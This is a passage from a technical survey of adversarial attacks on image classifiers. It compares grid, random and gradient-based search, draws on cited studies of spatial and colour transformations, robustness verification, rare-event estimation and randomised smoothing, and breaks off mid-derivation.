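
Conversely, a grid can be impractical on a problem that is easy for other methods. *Feedback Descent* (2025), a paper on optimising text through comparisons, proves this for a smooth hill with a single peak, f(z) = −(μ/2)‖z − z*‖² up to a constant. The points whose value is within ε of the maximum form a ball of radius ρ = √(2ε/μ) around the peak. The paper shows that a grid guaranteed to have a point in this ball, wherever the peak lies in a region of radius R, needs at least (R/ρ)^d points, which is again 10^d when R = 1 and ρ = 0.1. One gradient step with step size 1/μ reaches the peak in any dimension.

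The grid spacing also has to shrink as the dimension d grows. A point can be as far as √d/2 spacings from the nearest grid point, which is 0.87 spacings in three dimensions and 27.7 in 3,072. To place a grid point within a Euclidean distance of 0.5 of every possible image of 3,072 numbers, the adversary would need 56 values per number, or about 10^5,370 candidates.

The d in these bounds is the dimension of the set being searched, which can be far smaller than the number of pixels. For example, all the rotated and shifted copies of one photograph form a three-dimensional set, even though each copy has thousands of pixel values. *A Distributional View of High Dimensional Optimization* (2025) proves a general version of Nesterov's result, replacing the Lipschitz condition with any fixed limit on how much the function can change over a given distance, and the box with a general domain. The number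 of evaluations is the number of small balls needed to cover the domain, which grows exponentially with the domain's own dimension.

### Rotations and translations

In such a set a grid can do better than gradients. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, let the adversary rotate an image by up to 30 degrees and shift it by up to about 10% of its size in each direction. The limit was 3 pixels for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 24 for ImageNet. A pixel at position (u, v), measured from the centre, moves to

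u′ = u cos θ − v sin θ + δu, v′ = u sin θ + v cos θ + δv.

The adversary looks for the δu, δv and θ that give the highest loss. The new positions rarely fall on the pixel grid, so the brightness of each new pixel is a weighted average of its neighbours. This makes the operation differentiable, so a white-box adversary can compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the three parameters.

Engstrom and colleagues compared three attacks:

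- The first-order attack started from a random transformation and took 200 PGD steps on the three parameters. Each step was 0.01 times a parameter's range.
- The grid attack tried all 775 combinations of five horizontal shifts, five vertical shifts and 31 angles. The angles were 2 degrees apart, and the shifts on the small images were 1.5 pixels apart.
- The worst-of-10 attack drew ten transformations at random and kept the most damaging one.

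The table gives the accuracy of networks with standard training. The figures for a single random transformation come from the same paper.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.31% | 92.62% | 75.96% |
| One random transformation | 94.23% | 60.93% | 63.39% |
| 200 gradient steps | 79.84% | 62.69% | 63.12% |
| Worst of 10 random draws | 73.32% | 20.13% | 47.83% |
| Grid of 775 | 26.02% | 2.80% | 31.42% |

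The gradient attack did worst of the three on every dataset, even though it was the only one that used the model's parameters. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, 200 steps from a random start did about as well as the random start alone. The grid used somewhat more computation, with 775 forward passes against the gradient attack's 200 forward and 200 backward passes. But the ten random draws needed only ten forward passes, so extra computation can't explain why they also beat the gradient attack. A fairer objection is that the gradient attack had only one starting point. Restarting it from several random transformations and keeping the best result would surely have helped, though part of the improvement would then come from the random draws.

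The gradient attack could also mislead someone comparing models. Engstrom and colleagues tested an MNIST network that had been hardened against ℓ∞ perturbations. It was slightly more accurate than the standard network under the gradient attack (81.23% versus 79.84%) but much less accurate under grid search (1.20% versus 26.02%). On ImageNet, a network trained on randomly rotated and shifted images scored 66.05% under the gradient attack, slightly above its accuracy on unmodified images, while grid search reduced its accuracy to 32.90%.

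The search also had to cover combinations of shifts and rotations. On MNIST, accuracy was 89.80% under the worst shift alone and 70.98% under the worst rotation alone, compared with 26.02% under the worst combination of the two. Trying the 25 shifts and the 31 angles separately would require only 56 candidates, but would miss most of the adversarial examples.

The classifiers fail even when rotating and shifting push no part of the object out of the frame. Engstrom and colleagues tested this by training other networks on images with a wide black border, so that nothing was lost. Grid search still reduced accuracy to 6.55% on CIFAR-10 and 15.38% on ImageNet.

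A grid of 775 candidates may also be too small to find the worst case. Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml (2019) used the same grid in *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* and confirmed that it found the most adversarial examples. In some experiments they also tried a grid of 7,500 transformations, which lowered accuracy only slightly. Accuracy on any grid is still an upper limit on accuracy under the worst transformation.

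### Why the gradients failed

Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss of a few images as a function of shift and rotation. The surfaces had many local maxima, and gradient ascent from a random start usually got stuck at a low one. The MNIST surfaces had fewer maxima but large flat regions, where the gradient is close to zero. The angles that fooled a network also didn't form one continuous range. An image might be misclassified at one angle, classified correctly a few degrees further on, and then misclassified again.

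The gradient here is probably also useful only for small shifts. The brightness of a shifted pixel is an average of its neighbours, so its derivative depends on how neighbouring pixels differ. This derivative describes the effect of moving the image by a fraction of a pixel, and may not be much help in predicting the effect of moving it by 20 pixels.

Gradient methods also face a non-concave loss in pixel space, but in earlier experiments the local maxima reached similar values, so it matters little which one the adversary finds. Engstrom and colleagues suggest that local maxima are such an obstacle to an adversary with three parameters because it has so few dimensions to search. This is plausible, since a point in pixel space is a local maximum only if the loss increases in none of the thousands of directions, whereas an adversary with three parameters has few directions in which to escape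 a poor maximum.

Low dimension helps the non-guided methods for a different reason, which is that adversarial transformations occupy a reasonable share of the space. Most images had only a few, but a significant fraction were misclassified at 20% or more of the grid points. For such an image, ten independent draws include at least one adversarial transformation with probability at least 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%. The share of adversarial transformations varies widely between images. If every CIFAR-10 image had the same 61% chance of being classified correctly after a random transformation, fewer than 1% would be classified correctly after each of ten such transformations, but 20% were.

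Running a full grid search during training would multiply the training time by hundreds, so Engstrom and colleagues trained on the worst of ten random transformations, which took about six times as long as standard training. This raised CIFAR-10 accuracy against the grid search from 2.80% to 69.17%, or to 71.15% when the training transformations covered a slightly wider range than the attack. When the network also took a majority vote over several random transformations of each test image, accuracy reached 82%.

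Oddly, gradients were useful for training. Yang and colleagues took five gradient steps on the shift and rotation of each training image, and found this a more efficient defence than training on the worst of ten or even 20 random draws. Their best CIFAR-10 model trained this way had a grid accuracy of 78.93%. A search that misses the worst example makes a model look more robust than it is when used for evaluation, but does little harm in training, which needs only a steady supply of fairly damaging examples.

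### Colour, brightness and contrast

With more parameters, the comparison can go the other way. Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness*, studied an adversary who changes an image in five ways, one after another:

- hue, anywhere on the colour circle;
- saturation, by a factor of 0.7 to 1.3;
- rotation, by up to 10 degrees either way;
- brightness, by up to 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1;
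- contrast, by a factor of 0.7 to 1.3.

They call such changes semantic because the image keeps its meaning even when many pixel values change a lot. Their search optimises one parameter at a time, taking ten PGD steps on it before moving to the next. The adversary runs the whole procedure from five starting points.

Gradient-based search with N parameters, T steps and R starting points takes N·T·R steps in total, which is 5 × 10 × 5 = 250 here. A grid with K values per parameter has K^N candidates. With five parameters, three values each give 243 candidates, about the same number, but five values give 3,125 and ten give 100,000. A sixth parameter would add 50 gradient steps, but it would increase the ten-value grid to a million candidates. Both methods also need an order in which to apply the changes. Five changes can be ordered in 120 ways, so Hsiung and colleagues fixed one order for the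 comparison to keep the grid manageable.

The gradient search fooled the classifiers more often than the grid did, with much less computation. Hsiung and colleagues attribute this to the gaps between grid points. For example, five hue values are 72 degrees apart on the colour circle even when evenly spaced, so the grid can easily miss a narrow range of hues that fools the classifier. Engstrom and colleagues could test an angle every 2 degrees because they had only two other parameters.

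The reversal likely has causes besides the increase from three parameters to five. Hsiung and colleagues used five starting points instead of one, and they searched a much smaller range of rotations. Brightness and contrast change every pixel smoothly and don't move anything, so their gradients should stay informative over a longer range. Hsiung and colleagues also optimised one parameter at a time, which seems to have helped, whereas Engstrom and colleagues had moved all their parameters together. When Hsiung and colleagues varied all the parameters together on CIFAR-10, the attack generally became weaker. With the five semantic changes in random order, the joint search fooled a network with standard training on 25% of the images it had classified correctly, against about 37% for the one-at-a-time search. They think the larger number of variables made the joint problem harder.

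### Guided search without gradients

An adversary with few parameters can use earlier answers to decide where the grid should be finer. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-Scale Neural Networks*, built a tool called GeoRobust on this idea, adapting a 1993 algorithm named DIRECT. It searches for the transformation that gives the lowest score g, the correct class's lead:

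1. Rescale the parameters so that the search space is a cube, and query its centre.
2. Divide the cube into thirds along each side, and query the centres of the new boxes.
3. Pick out the boxes that could contain the minimum. A box qualifies if its centre has a low score or if it is large enough to hide one.
4. Divide those boxes in the same way, and repeat until the budget runs out.

The search doesn't need the Lipschitz constant, which is NP-hard to compute exactly for a network. It keeps every box that would look best for some possible value of the constant.

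Wang and colleagues tested GeoRobust on ResNet-50, an ImageNet classifier, with rotations of up to 20 degrees, shifts of up to 22.4 pixels and scaling by up to 10%. The network's accuracy fell from 74% to 46% under both GeoRobust and grid search, and to 49% under random draws. For rotation alone, all three methods gave 58%, so the random draws fell behind only when there were more parameters. GeoRobust took 4.5 seconds per image with four parameters. The grid needed 250,000 evaluations for one of the comparisons.

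The saving is real, but Nesterov's bound still applies. Wang and colleagues prove that their method may need on the order of (L/ε)^d iterations. If it has to divide every box, it tests a full grid, which for four parameters and five rounds of division means 3^20, or about 3.5 billion, queries. In *LIPO+*, Serré, Beja-Battais and colleagues (2024) found a similar limit for another family of methods. These draw random candidates and evaluate only those that could still beat the current best under the Lipschitz condition. They proved that such methods quickly turn into plain random sampling as the dimension grows, and formalised the proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. In high dimension, each evaluation rules out so little of the space that almost every new candidate could still beat the current best.

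Wang and colleagues also compared 18 ImageNet classifiers under all the transformations together. The share of images they counted as verified ranged from 9.0% for ResNet-34 to 58.2% for BEiT, a large vision transformer, and larger networks tended to do better. Hardening Inception v3 against pixel perturbations again helped little, raising its share from 24.2% to 27.0%. The word "verified" overstates these results, because the calculation assumes that the score never changes faster than the steepest slope seen between queried points. For single transformations on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the verified accuracy matched the grid's exactly, which supports the calculation but doesn't prove it correct.

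### Proving that nothing lies between the grid points

A proof has to cover every transformation in a range, including those between grid points. In *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation*, Batten, Zheng and colleagues (2024) developed a way to do this for rotation, scaling, shearing and translation, and settled up to 32% more test cases than earlier methods. In *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026) extended it to camera movements, which change the perspective of flat objects such as traffic signs and runways.

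As the camera turns, the brightness of each pixel follows a curve. The method samples this curve at a few angles and fits straight lines just above and below the samples. The curve may still cross the lines between samples, so the method uses a Lipschitz search to find an upper limit on how far it could cross, then moves the lines outwards by that amount. Every possible image now lies between the lines, and a separate program, the verifier, tries to prove that the network gives them all the same label. For rotations of up to 5 degrees, Durand and colleagues cut the time needed to find the lines from 910 to 99 seconds per CIFAR-10 image.

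They then tested 100 images from each of three datasets against one camera movement at a time. For a sideways turn of up to 5 degrees, the verifier proved that the label stayed the same for 25% of the MNIST images and 7% of the CIFAR-10 images. For an upward or downward tilt of the same size, the figures were 5% and 10%. On a set of German traffic signs, it could not prove this for any image under any movement, though 178 of those runs hit the time limit. For a classifier used to tell pilots whether the runway is visible, it proved that the label stayed the same for 16% of images when the camera moved by 10 centimetres, and for 1% when it turned by 1 degree.

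The verifier can fail to find a proof for an image even when no adversarial example exists, because the space between the lines also contains images that no camera movement could produce, and the verifier has to rule those out too. The problem gets worse as the range widens and the curves bend more. On MNIST, the share of images with a proof for a sideways turn fell from 76% at 1 degree to 25% at 5 degrees and to zero at 10. The usual remedy is to split the range into shorter intervals and verify each one separately. This takes little computation for a single angle, but a camera has three angles and three directions of movement, and splitting each of the six ranges into ten intervals would give a million cases per image.

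## Random sampling and why it rarely finds small perturbations

An adversary who samples at random can try any number of perturbations, whatever the dimension, because there is no grid to fill. But each draw becomes less likely to work as the dimension grows. Ten random draws were enough to fool many classifiers when the adversary could only rotate and shift the image, which gave it three parameters. With 3,072 pixel values to vary, ten draws almost never find a small perturbation that works.

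### How far a random direction has to go

Suppose the decision boundary near an image is flat and lies at distance r. The shortest path across it follows the unit vector n, which is perpendicular to the boundary. If the adversary moves a distance t along another unit vector u, it gets only t(u·n) closer to the boundary, so it has to travel r/(u·n) to cross.

The squares of the d components of a random unit vector u add up to 1, so by symmetry each has an average square of 1/d. If we rotate the axes so that one points along n, u·n is one of these components, so its typical size is 1/√d. A step in a typical random direction must therefore be about √d times r to reach the boundary, or about 55 times r with 3,072 inputs. Half of all directions point away from the boundary and never cross it.

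In the running example of the linear classifier, r is 0.5, so a typical random perturbation needs a length of about 28 to change the label. This is a root-mean-square change of 0.5 per pixel value, or half the range from black to white, so the perturbation would ruin the picture long before it reached that length.

Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, proved the √d law for linear classifiers. They measured robustness to noise by the largest radius at which random perturbations change the label no more than a chosen fraction of the time. For a fraction of 1%, they proved that this radius is between 0.31√d and 1.07√d times the distance to the decision boundary, averaged over the data.

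They also measured both distances on handwritten fours and fives, scaled so that each image had length 1. For a linear support vector machine, the average distance was 0.08 for adversarial perturbations and 0.97 for random ones, a ratio of 12. A flat boundary should give this ratio, because u·n is close to normally distributed and exceeds 2.33/√d only 1% of the time. With d = 784, √d/2.33 is 12. Classifiers with curved boundaries, built from polynomials of degree two and three, had ratios of 11 and 10.

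### The chance that a draw crosses a flat boundary

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, bound the success rate of a single draw. If the adversary draws a perturbation uniformly from a ball of radius R, the chance that it crosses a flat boundary at distance r is at most

½(1 − r²/R²)^(d/2).

The proof compares two volumes:

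1. The successful draws fill a cap, the part of the ball that lies beyond the boundary.
2. Draw a second ball of radius √(R² − r²) around the boundary point nearest to the image. Every point of the cap lies inside the far half of this smaller ball.
3. Volume in d dimensions grows with the dth power of the radius, so half of the smaller ball makes up ½(1 − r²/R²)^(d/2) of the original one.

With R = 5r, the smaller ball has a radius of 4.9r, only 2% less than the original. But the bound depends on 0.98 raised to the power 3,072, and comes to about 3 × 10^-28. (The exact volume of the cap is smaller, at about 2 × 10^-29.) An adversary that tried a million images per second with a success rate of 3 × 10^-28 would wait about 100 trillion years for its first success.

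The table gives the bound for other dimensions and radii.

| Dimension d | R = 2r | R = 5r | R = 10r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.32 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| 784 | 5 × 10^-50 | 6 × 10^-8 | 0.01 |
| 3,072 | 6 × 10^-193 | 3 × 10^-28 | 10^-7 |
| 150,528 | 2 × 10^-9,404 | 2 × 10^-1,335 | 2 × 10^-329 |

Sampling from another shape doesn't help much. As Sutton and colleagues point out, random points from a high-dimensional cube or a Gaussian distribution nearly all have about the same length, so they behave much like points from a ball. For the same linear classifier with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, an adversary that knows the weights can lower the score by 1.74. Raising or lowering each input by 8/255 at random typically moves the score by 0.03. The adversary needs a drop of 0.5, which is 16 standard deviations of that random change.

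More draws don't help much either. For a flat boundary in 3,072 dimensions, the normal approximation gives the sampling radius at which the adversary has an even chance of at least one success:

| Number of draws | Sampling radius needed |
|---|---|
| 10 | 37r |
| 2,000 | 16r |
| 1 million | 11r |
| 1 billion | 9r |

This also limits what an engineer can learn from a random test that finds nothing. If 2,000 draws of length R all leave the label unchanged, the engineer can be 95% confident that a flat boundary lies no closer than R/19. A billion such draws would raise that distance only to about R/10.

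### When the boundary distance shrinks with the dimension

The exponential decay depends on r/R staying fixed as d grows. Sutton and colleagues construct an exception in which two classes fill two half-balls that touch along their flat faces, with the decision boundary between them. In high dimension almost all the volume of a half-ball lies close to its flat face, so a typical data point is only about 1/√d from the boundary. A random perturbation of length R moves the point towards or away from the boundary by about R/√d. Both distances shrink at the same rate, so the chance of crossing stays above a fixed positive number in any dimension.

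Even then, random sampling falls behind. Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2026), in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, calculate how often a linear classifier has an adversarial example within a budget ε. They count only perturbations that leave the score of the true labelling rule unchanged, so that the classifier is wrong and the input hasn't really become something else. For Gaussian data with inputs of length about 1, a Euclidean budget and a classifier whose weights have correlation m with the true rule, the probability is

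2Φ(ε√d √(1 − m²)) − 1,

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z.

For m = 0.9 and ε = 0.05, the formula gives 46% in 784 dimensions, 77% in 3,072 and practically 100% in 150,528. In the same setting, one random perturbation of length 0.05 changes the label of about 1.6% of inputs, whatever the dimension. So small adversarial examples become more common as the dimension grows, but a random draw is no more likely to find one.

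### Searching a random subspace

Adding a little guidance to random search makes a large difference. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) studies an adversary who picks a random subspace of m dimensions and then looks for the shortest successful perturbation inside it. With m = 1, the adversary searches along a single random direction. With m = d, the input dimension, this becomes the ordinary adversarial search.

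Suppose an adversary searches a random m-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional input space, and a flat decision boundary lies at distance r from the input. The best direction in the subspace is the projection of the boundary's normal onto it. The projection of a unit normal has a typical length of √(m/d), so the adversary has to travel about r√(d/m) to reach the boundary. If the subspace has 1% of the dimensions, that distance is about 10r. For a small colour image, 1% is 31 dimensions, and an adversary that draws random directions from the full space would need about 50 million draws for an even chance of success at the same distance.

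Real networks have curved boundaries, so Fawzi and colleagues also proved a version of the law for gently curved ones. They measure the curvature by fitting balls against the boundary from either side. The smallest ball must have a radius of at least 5d/m times the boundary distance r, multiplied by a safety factor that approaches 1 when m is large. For m = d/100, the radius must be at least about 500r. For a single direction in 3,072 dimensions, it must be more than 15,000r even before applying the safety factor, which is also large in this case. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the law may still hold for a network that doesn't meet it.

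They tested the law on four image networks, using 1,000 images for each and subspaces with between a quarter and a hundredth of the dimensions. They divided each measured distance by √(d/m) times the boundary distance, so a perfect fit would give 1. The averages ran from 1.00 to 1.10. Individual results varied more, with a standard deviation of 0.34 for the smallest subspaces on MNIST, which have only about eight dimensions. These results support the claim that the boundary is nearly flat out to roughly ten times the boundary distance. The experiments didn't include single random directions, where the predicted distances are 28 to 388 times the boundary distance.

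In plots of two-dimensional slices through the networks' input spaces, the decision boundaries also looked nearly flat, except at corners where the boundaries of different classes meet. The theorem allows such corners because it restricts only the boundary between each pair of classes.

The subspace does not have to be entirely random. In a demonstration, Fawzi and colleagues restricted the perturbation to combinations of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" at random positions and sizes in the image. The subspace had about 1/228 as many dimensions as the full space, but a perturbation too faint to see still made the network classify the picture as a pineapple.

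### Two thousand draws per image

Sutton and colleagues compared random and adversarial perturbations. They split CIFAR-10 into two-class problems, such as aeroplanes against cats, and trained a separate network for each. For every correctly classified image, they computed the gradient of the loss once and tried 256 step lengths along it, from 0 to 5. The shortest step that changed the label was their estimate of r. They then drew 2,000 perturbations from balls with radii of 1, 2, 5 and 10 times this estimate, and counted an image as flipped if any of the 2,000 changed its label.

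They did the same for pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and German traffic signs, and for two existing ImageNet networks with all 1,000 classes. The table gives the results on test images. The first three rows are medians over several class pairs, and the last three columns include only images that were vulnerable to the gradient attack.

| Data | Open to attack | Flipped at R = 2r | Flipped at R = 5r | Flipped at R = 10r |
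|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90% | 0.17% | 2.6% | 41% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 53% | 0.09% | 13% | 57% |
| Traffic signs | 77% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 94% | almost none | almost none | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG-19 | 97% | almost none | almost none | 1.4% |

Trying different step lengths along a single gradient succeeded on most CIFAR-10 images, while 2,000 random draws at twice the length succeeded on about one in 600 of those images. The ImageNet networks resisted random noise best, as expected from their larger input dimension.

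The 41% at R = 10r isn't much of a success for the adversary, because these perturbations are no longer small. For one picture of a cat, the gradient attack needed a perturbation of length 1.94, which changed no pixel value by more than 0.19. The random perturbations had a length of 19.4 and changed some values by more than 1.6, on a scale that runs from 0 to 1. Only 83 of the 2,000 draws changed the cat's label, and for one picture of an aeroplane only 4 did.

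Still, random sampling succeeded far more often than the flat-boundary bound allows. In 3,072 dimensions with R = 5r, the bound puts the chance that at least one of 2,000 draws succeeds at no more than 6 × 10^-25, but the observed rate was 2.6%. With R = 10r, the bound is about 0.02% and the observed rate was 41%. On ImageNet, the bound is more than 300 orders of magnitude below the observed rate.

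The most likely reason is that the estimates of r are too high. Sutton and colleagues say that their attack gives only an upper limit on the boundary distance, since a single gradient direction is rarely the shortest path to the boundary. Their results also contain direct evidence of overestimates. A few images, including 0.26% of the test images for birds against cats, flipped at R = r, which can't happen if r is correct.

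The attack's errors in estimating r needn't be very large to explain the CIFAR-10 figures. If the boundary is flat in 3,072 dimensions, there is an even chance that at least one of 2,000 draws flips the label when R is 16 times the true distance. An image will therefore probably flip at "5r" if the attack overestimated r by a factor of 3.3, and at "10r" if it overestimated r by a factor of 1.6. If the attack was off by 3.3 on a few percent of images and by 1.6 on about two fifths of them, a perfectly flat boundary would produce roughly those figures. Sutton and colleagues didn't measure the errors, so this is an inference from the geometry, but errors of this size seem plausible for a one-step attack.

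On ImageNet, the attack would have to overestimate the distance to the boundary by a factor of about 11 on one or two images in a hundred. The coarse step lengths, spaced 0.02 apart, may be partly responsible, because the attack would report 0.02 for an image only 0.001 from the boundary.

Curvature probably contributes as well, because more random directions reach the boundary if it bends around the image. If the boundary were a sphere of radius r centred on the image, every draw longer than r would succeed. Having many flat boundaries nearby isn't enough, because a thousand of them at distance r would raise the chance per draw only from 3 × 10^-28 to 3 × 10^-25. Given how well the √(d/m) law fits, curvature seems unlikely to be the main cause at moderate distances. It's harder to tell whether it is at R = 10r. Sutton and colleagues didn't clip the noisy images before classifying them, so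 the networks received pixel values that no real image can have, and nobody knows how flat the boundary is at that distance.

### Errors in noise and the boundary distance

Random draws can reveal roughly how far away the boundary is, even when none of them is close to the shortest perturbation. Suppose we add Gaussian noise to an image, changing each pixel value by an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The part of this noise that points along the normal of a flat boundary also has standard deviation σ, in any dimension. The noise therefore crosses the boundary with probability μ = Φ(−r/σ). Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, turn this around to get the distance from the error rate:

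r = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ).

On the linear classifier with r = 0.5, noise with σ = 0.2 changes the label 0.62% of the time. In 100,000 draws, an engineer would find about 620 errors and could calculate from that rate that the boundary is 0.5 away. But each misclassified image would be at a distance of about 11 from the original, because the typical length of the noise is σ√d.

Ford and colleagues use a similar example to explain why adversarial examples seem so surprising. If a linear classifier has a 1% error rate under noise with σ = 0.1, the nearest error is 0.23 from the original image. In three dimensions, the noise has a typical length of 0.17, which is similar. In 3,072 dimensions, its typical length is 5.54, so the nearest error is 24 times closer than a typical noisy image. A classifier can therefore seem to handle heavy noise well but fail under a tiny perturbation, even though its boundary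 is not unusual.

To test whether real networks behave this way, Ford and colleagues found the σ at which noise caused errors 1% of the time for each test image, then used PGD to look for the nearest error. For most of the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks they tried, the relation between σ and the distance to the nearest error was close to that for a flat boundary. A CIFAR-10 network trained on adversarial examples deviated most, with its nearest errors farther away than expected from its σ values.

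For a single image, the formula can be quite inaccurate. An ImageNet network classified a picture of a panda as a miniature poodle 0.1% of the time when noise with σ = 0.08 was added. The formula predicts a distance of 0.246 to the nearest image classified as "miniature poodle", but a targeted PGD attack found one at 0.189. An untargeted attack found an image with another wrong label, "indri", at only 0.024.

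A version of this result also holds for any classifier, however curved its boundary. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, if the error rate in noise, μ, is below one half, at least half of the noisy images lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. A flat boundary reaches this limit exactly, so no other shape keeps the errors farther from the noisy images for the same error rate. The five networks that Ford and colleagues tested came close to the limit.

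The theorem concerns noisy images, but an adversary usually starts from a clean one, which sits at the centre of the noise and could in principle be far from every error. In one such case, Ford and colleagues found that an MNIST network trained on adversarial examples resisted small perturbations better than an ordinary network but handled noise no better. Low error in noise and a distant boundary usually occur together, but one doesn't prove the other.

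The formula also suggests why training on noisy images is a weak defence. Reducing the error rate from 1% to 0.1% at a fixed σ increases the boundary distance by only a third. Doubling the distance would require an error rate of about 0.00017%, at which point there would be almost no errors for the network to learn from during training. Ford and colleagues found that training on noise moderately improved robustness to adversarial perturbations. In two-class experiments, Sutton and colleagues found that it had little effect on how many images were open to attack, and that heavy noise made the networks much less accurate. In the automobile-versus-bird experiment, training with uniform noise of up to 0.5 per pixel value lowered test accuracy from 96.65% to 92.05%, while the share of images open to attack rose from 86% to 98%.

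### Estimating very small probabilities

Sometimes the engineer really does want the probability that a random perturbation causes an error, for example when failures come from chance and not from an attacker. Plain sampling needs at least 1/p draws, on average, to see a single failure of probability p. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, use a method from the statistics of rare events, adaptive multi-level splitting, which breaks one very unlikely event into a chain of fairly likely ones:

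1. Draw 10,000 random perturbations and read the classifier's scores for each.
2. Keep the tenth that come closest to a wrong label, and take the worst score among them as the new threshold.
3. Copy the survivors until there are 10,000 again. Move each copy about at random, 1,000 times in their main experiment, rejecting any move that falls back below the threshold.
4. Repeat until the threshold reaches the decision boundary. Each round contributes a factor of one tenth, and the last one contributes whatever share of the perturbations is over the boundary.

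An event of probability 3 × 10^-28 would take 27 full rounds and a final round with a share of 0.3, or about 280 million evaluations in total. Plain sampling would need more than 10^27.

Webb and colleagues first tested this on a small network with six inputs that predicts whether two cars will collide. An exact solver had already identified the 172 of 500 safety properties that the network could violate. Plain sampling, with 10 billion draws per property, found violations of all but the 8 rarest. Splitting found all 172, typically taking 3 seconds per property where plain sampling took 3 minutes. Neither method raised a false alarm, since both report a violation only after finding one. Random sampling can therefore fail even in six dimensions if the region it has to hit is small enough.

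Splitting is a guided search because it builds on earlier scores. It is closely related to accept-or-reject random search, and it produces both adversarial examples and a probability.

Splitting can still miss adversarial examples. When no violation exists, the thresholds would keep approaching the boundary indefinitely, so Webb and colleagues stop once the estimated probability falls below a limit, and report zero. In one set of MNIST experiments the limit was e^-250, or about 10^-109. But if a flat boundary in 784 dimensions lies at four fifths of the radius of a Euclidean ball, the region beyond it takes up less than e^-400 of the ball, by the cap bound. Splitting would then report zero although an adversarial example lies well within the budget. Webb and colleagues accept this limitation, writing that the distance to the nearest failure may matter more than how common failures are when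 there is an effective adversary.

### Randomised smoothing

If random noise is so bad at finding adversarial examples, it may seem odd that one of the best-known defences relies on it. Randomised smoothing starts from an ordinary classifier f, adds Gaussian noise to the input many times, and returns the label that f gives most often. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved a tight guarantee for this procedure. If f returns the most common label with probability p_a and the runner-up with probability p_b, no perturbation with a Euclidean length below

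(σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_a) − Φ⁻¹(p_b))

can change the smoothed label. With σ = 0.5, p_a = 0.9 and p_b = 0.1, this certified radius is 0.64.

Sutton and colleagues list this method among those that would need exponentially many samples to detect or defend against adversarial examples. They are right about detection, but the certificate doesn't depend on finding them. It applies to the smoothed classifier, which is a different function from f. *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* (2020) describes the certified radius as a lower bound on the smallest adversarial perturbation of the smoothed classifier.

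Suppose f outputs "cat" everywhere around a picture except in a tiny region 0.01 away, where it outputs "dog". Gaussian noise practically never lands in that region, so p_a is almost 1 and the certified radius is large. The adversarial example against f still exists, but it doesn't fool the smoothed classifier, because f outputs "cat" for nearly all the noisy copies of that input too.

With only two labels, p_b = 1 − p_a and the certified radius becomes σΦ⁻¹(p_a), the same formula that Ford and colleagues use to estimate boundary distance from errors on noisy inputs. For an ordinary network, the formula gives an estimate that relies on a nearly flat boundary, but for the smoothed classifier it gives a guarantee, because a flat boundary is the worst case for a given p_a. On the linear classifier with r = 0.5, smoothing does not move the decision boundary, and noise with σ = 0.2 gives p_a =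 0.9938 and a certified radius of exactly 0.5.

The dimension doesn't appear in the formula, so the number of samples needn't grow with it, but it does grow quickly with the radius. To certify a radius of 4σ at 95% confidence, the engineer needs about 95,000 noisy copies that all receive the same label, and for 5σ about 10 million. Because the engineer estimates p_a from samples, the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong.

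A larger σ gives a larger radius for the same p_a, but f must then classify much noisier images. With σ = 0.5, the noise on a small colour image has a typical length of 28. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) cites several negative results suggesting that smoothed models inherently trade accuracy for robustness. Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet images at a radius of 0.5, when no other certified defence had proved feasible on that dataset. Five years later, *Certified PEFTSmoothing* (2024) still called smoothing the state of the art for certifying images in the ℓ2 norm.

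## Gradient-based search step by step

Random draws fail in high dimension because almost none of them point towards the decision boundary. An adversary with white-box access can compute a good direction, at least for a short step. The input gradient ∇g(x) lists the score's d partial derivatives, each of which is the rate at which the score changes when one input changes and the others stay fixed. A small perturbation δ therefore changes the score by about ∇g(x)·δ. For the linear classifier, the gradient is w everywhere and this estimate is exact. For a neural network, the gradient differs from point to point, so the adversary has to recompute it as the search moves.

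### One backward pass for all the derivatives

An adversary could estimate the gradient by changing one input at a time, but that takes 3,073 evaluations for a small colour image with 3,072 inputs. Backpropagation, which engineers also use to train neural networks, computes all the derivatives in one backward pass through the network.

The gradient that Biggio and colleagues derived for their 2013 attack shows where the saving comes from. Their network has one layer of hidden units, and a sigmoid function squeezes each unit's output and the final output p into the range from 0 to 1. Let v_ki be the weight from input i to hidden unit k, a_k the output of that unit, and w_k the weight from the unit to the final output. By the chain rule,

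∂p/∂x_i = p(1 − p) Σ_k w_k a_k(1 − a_k) v_ki.

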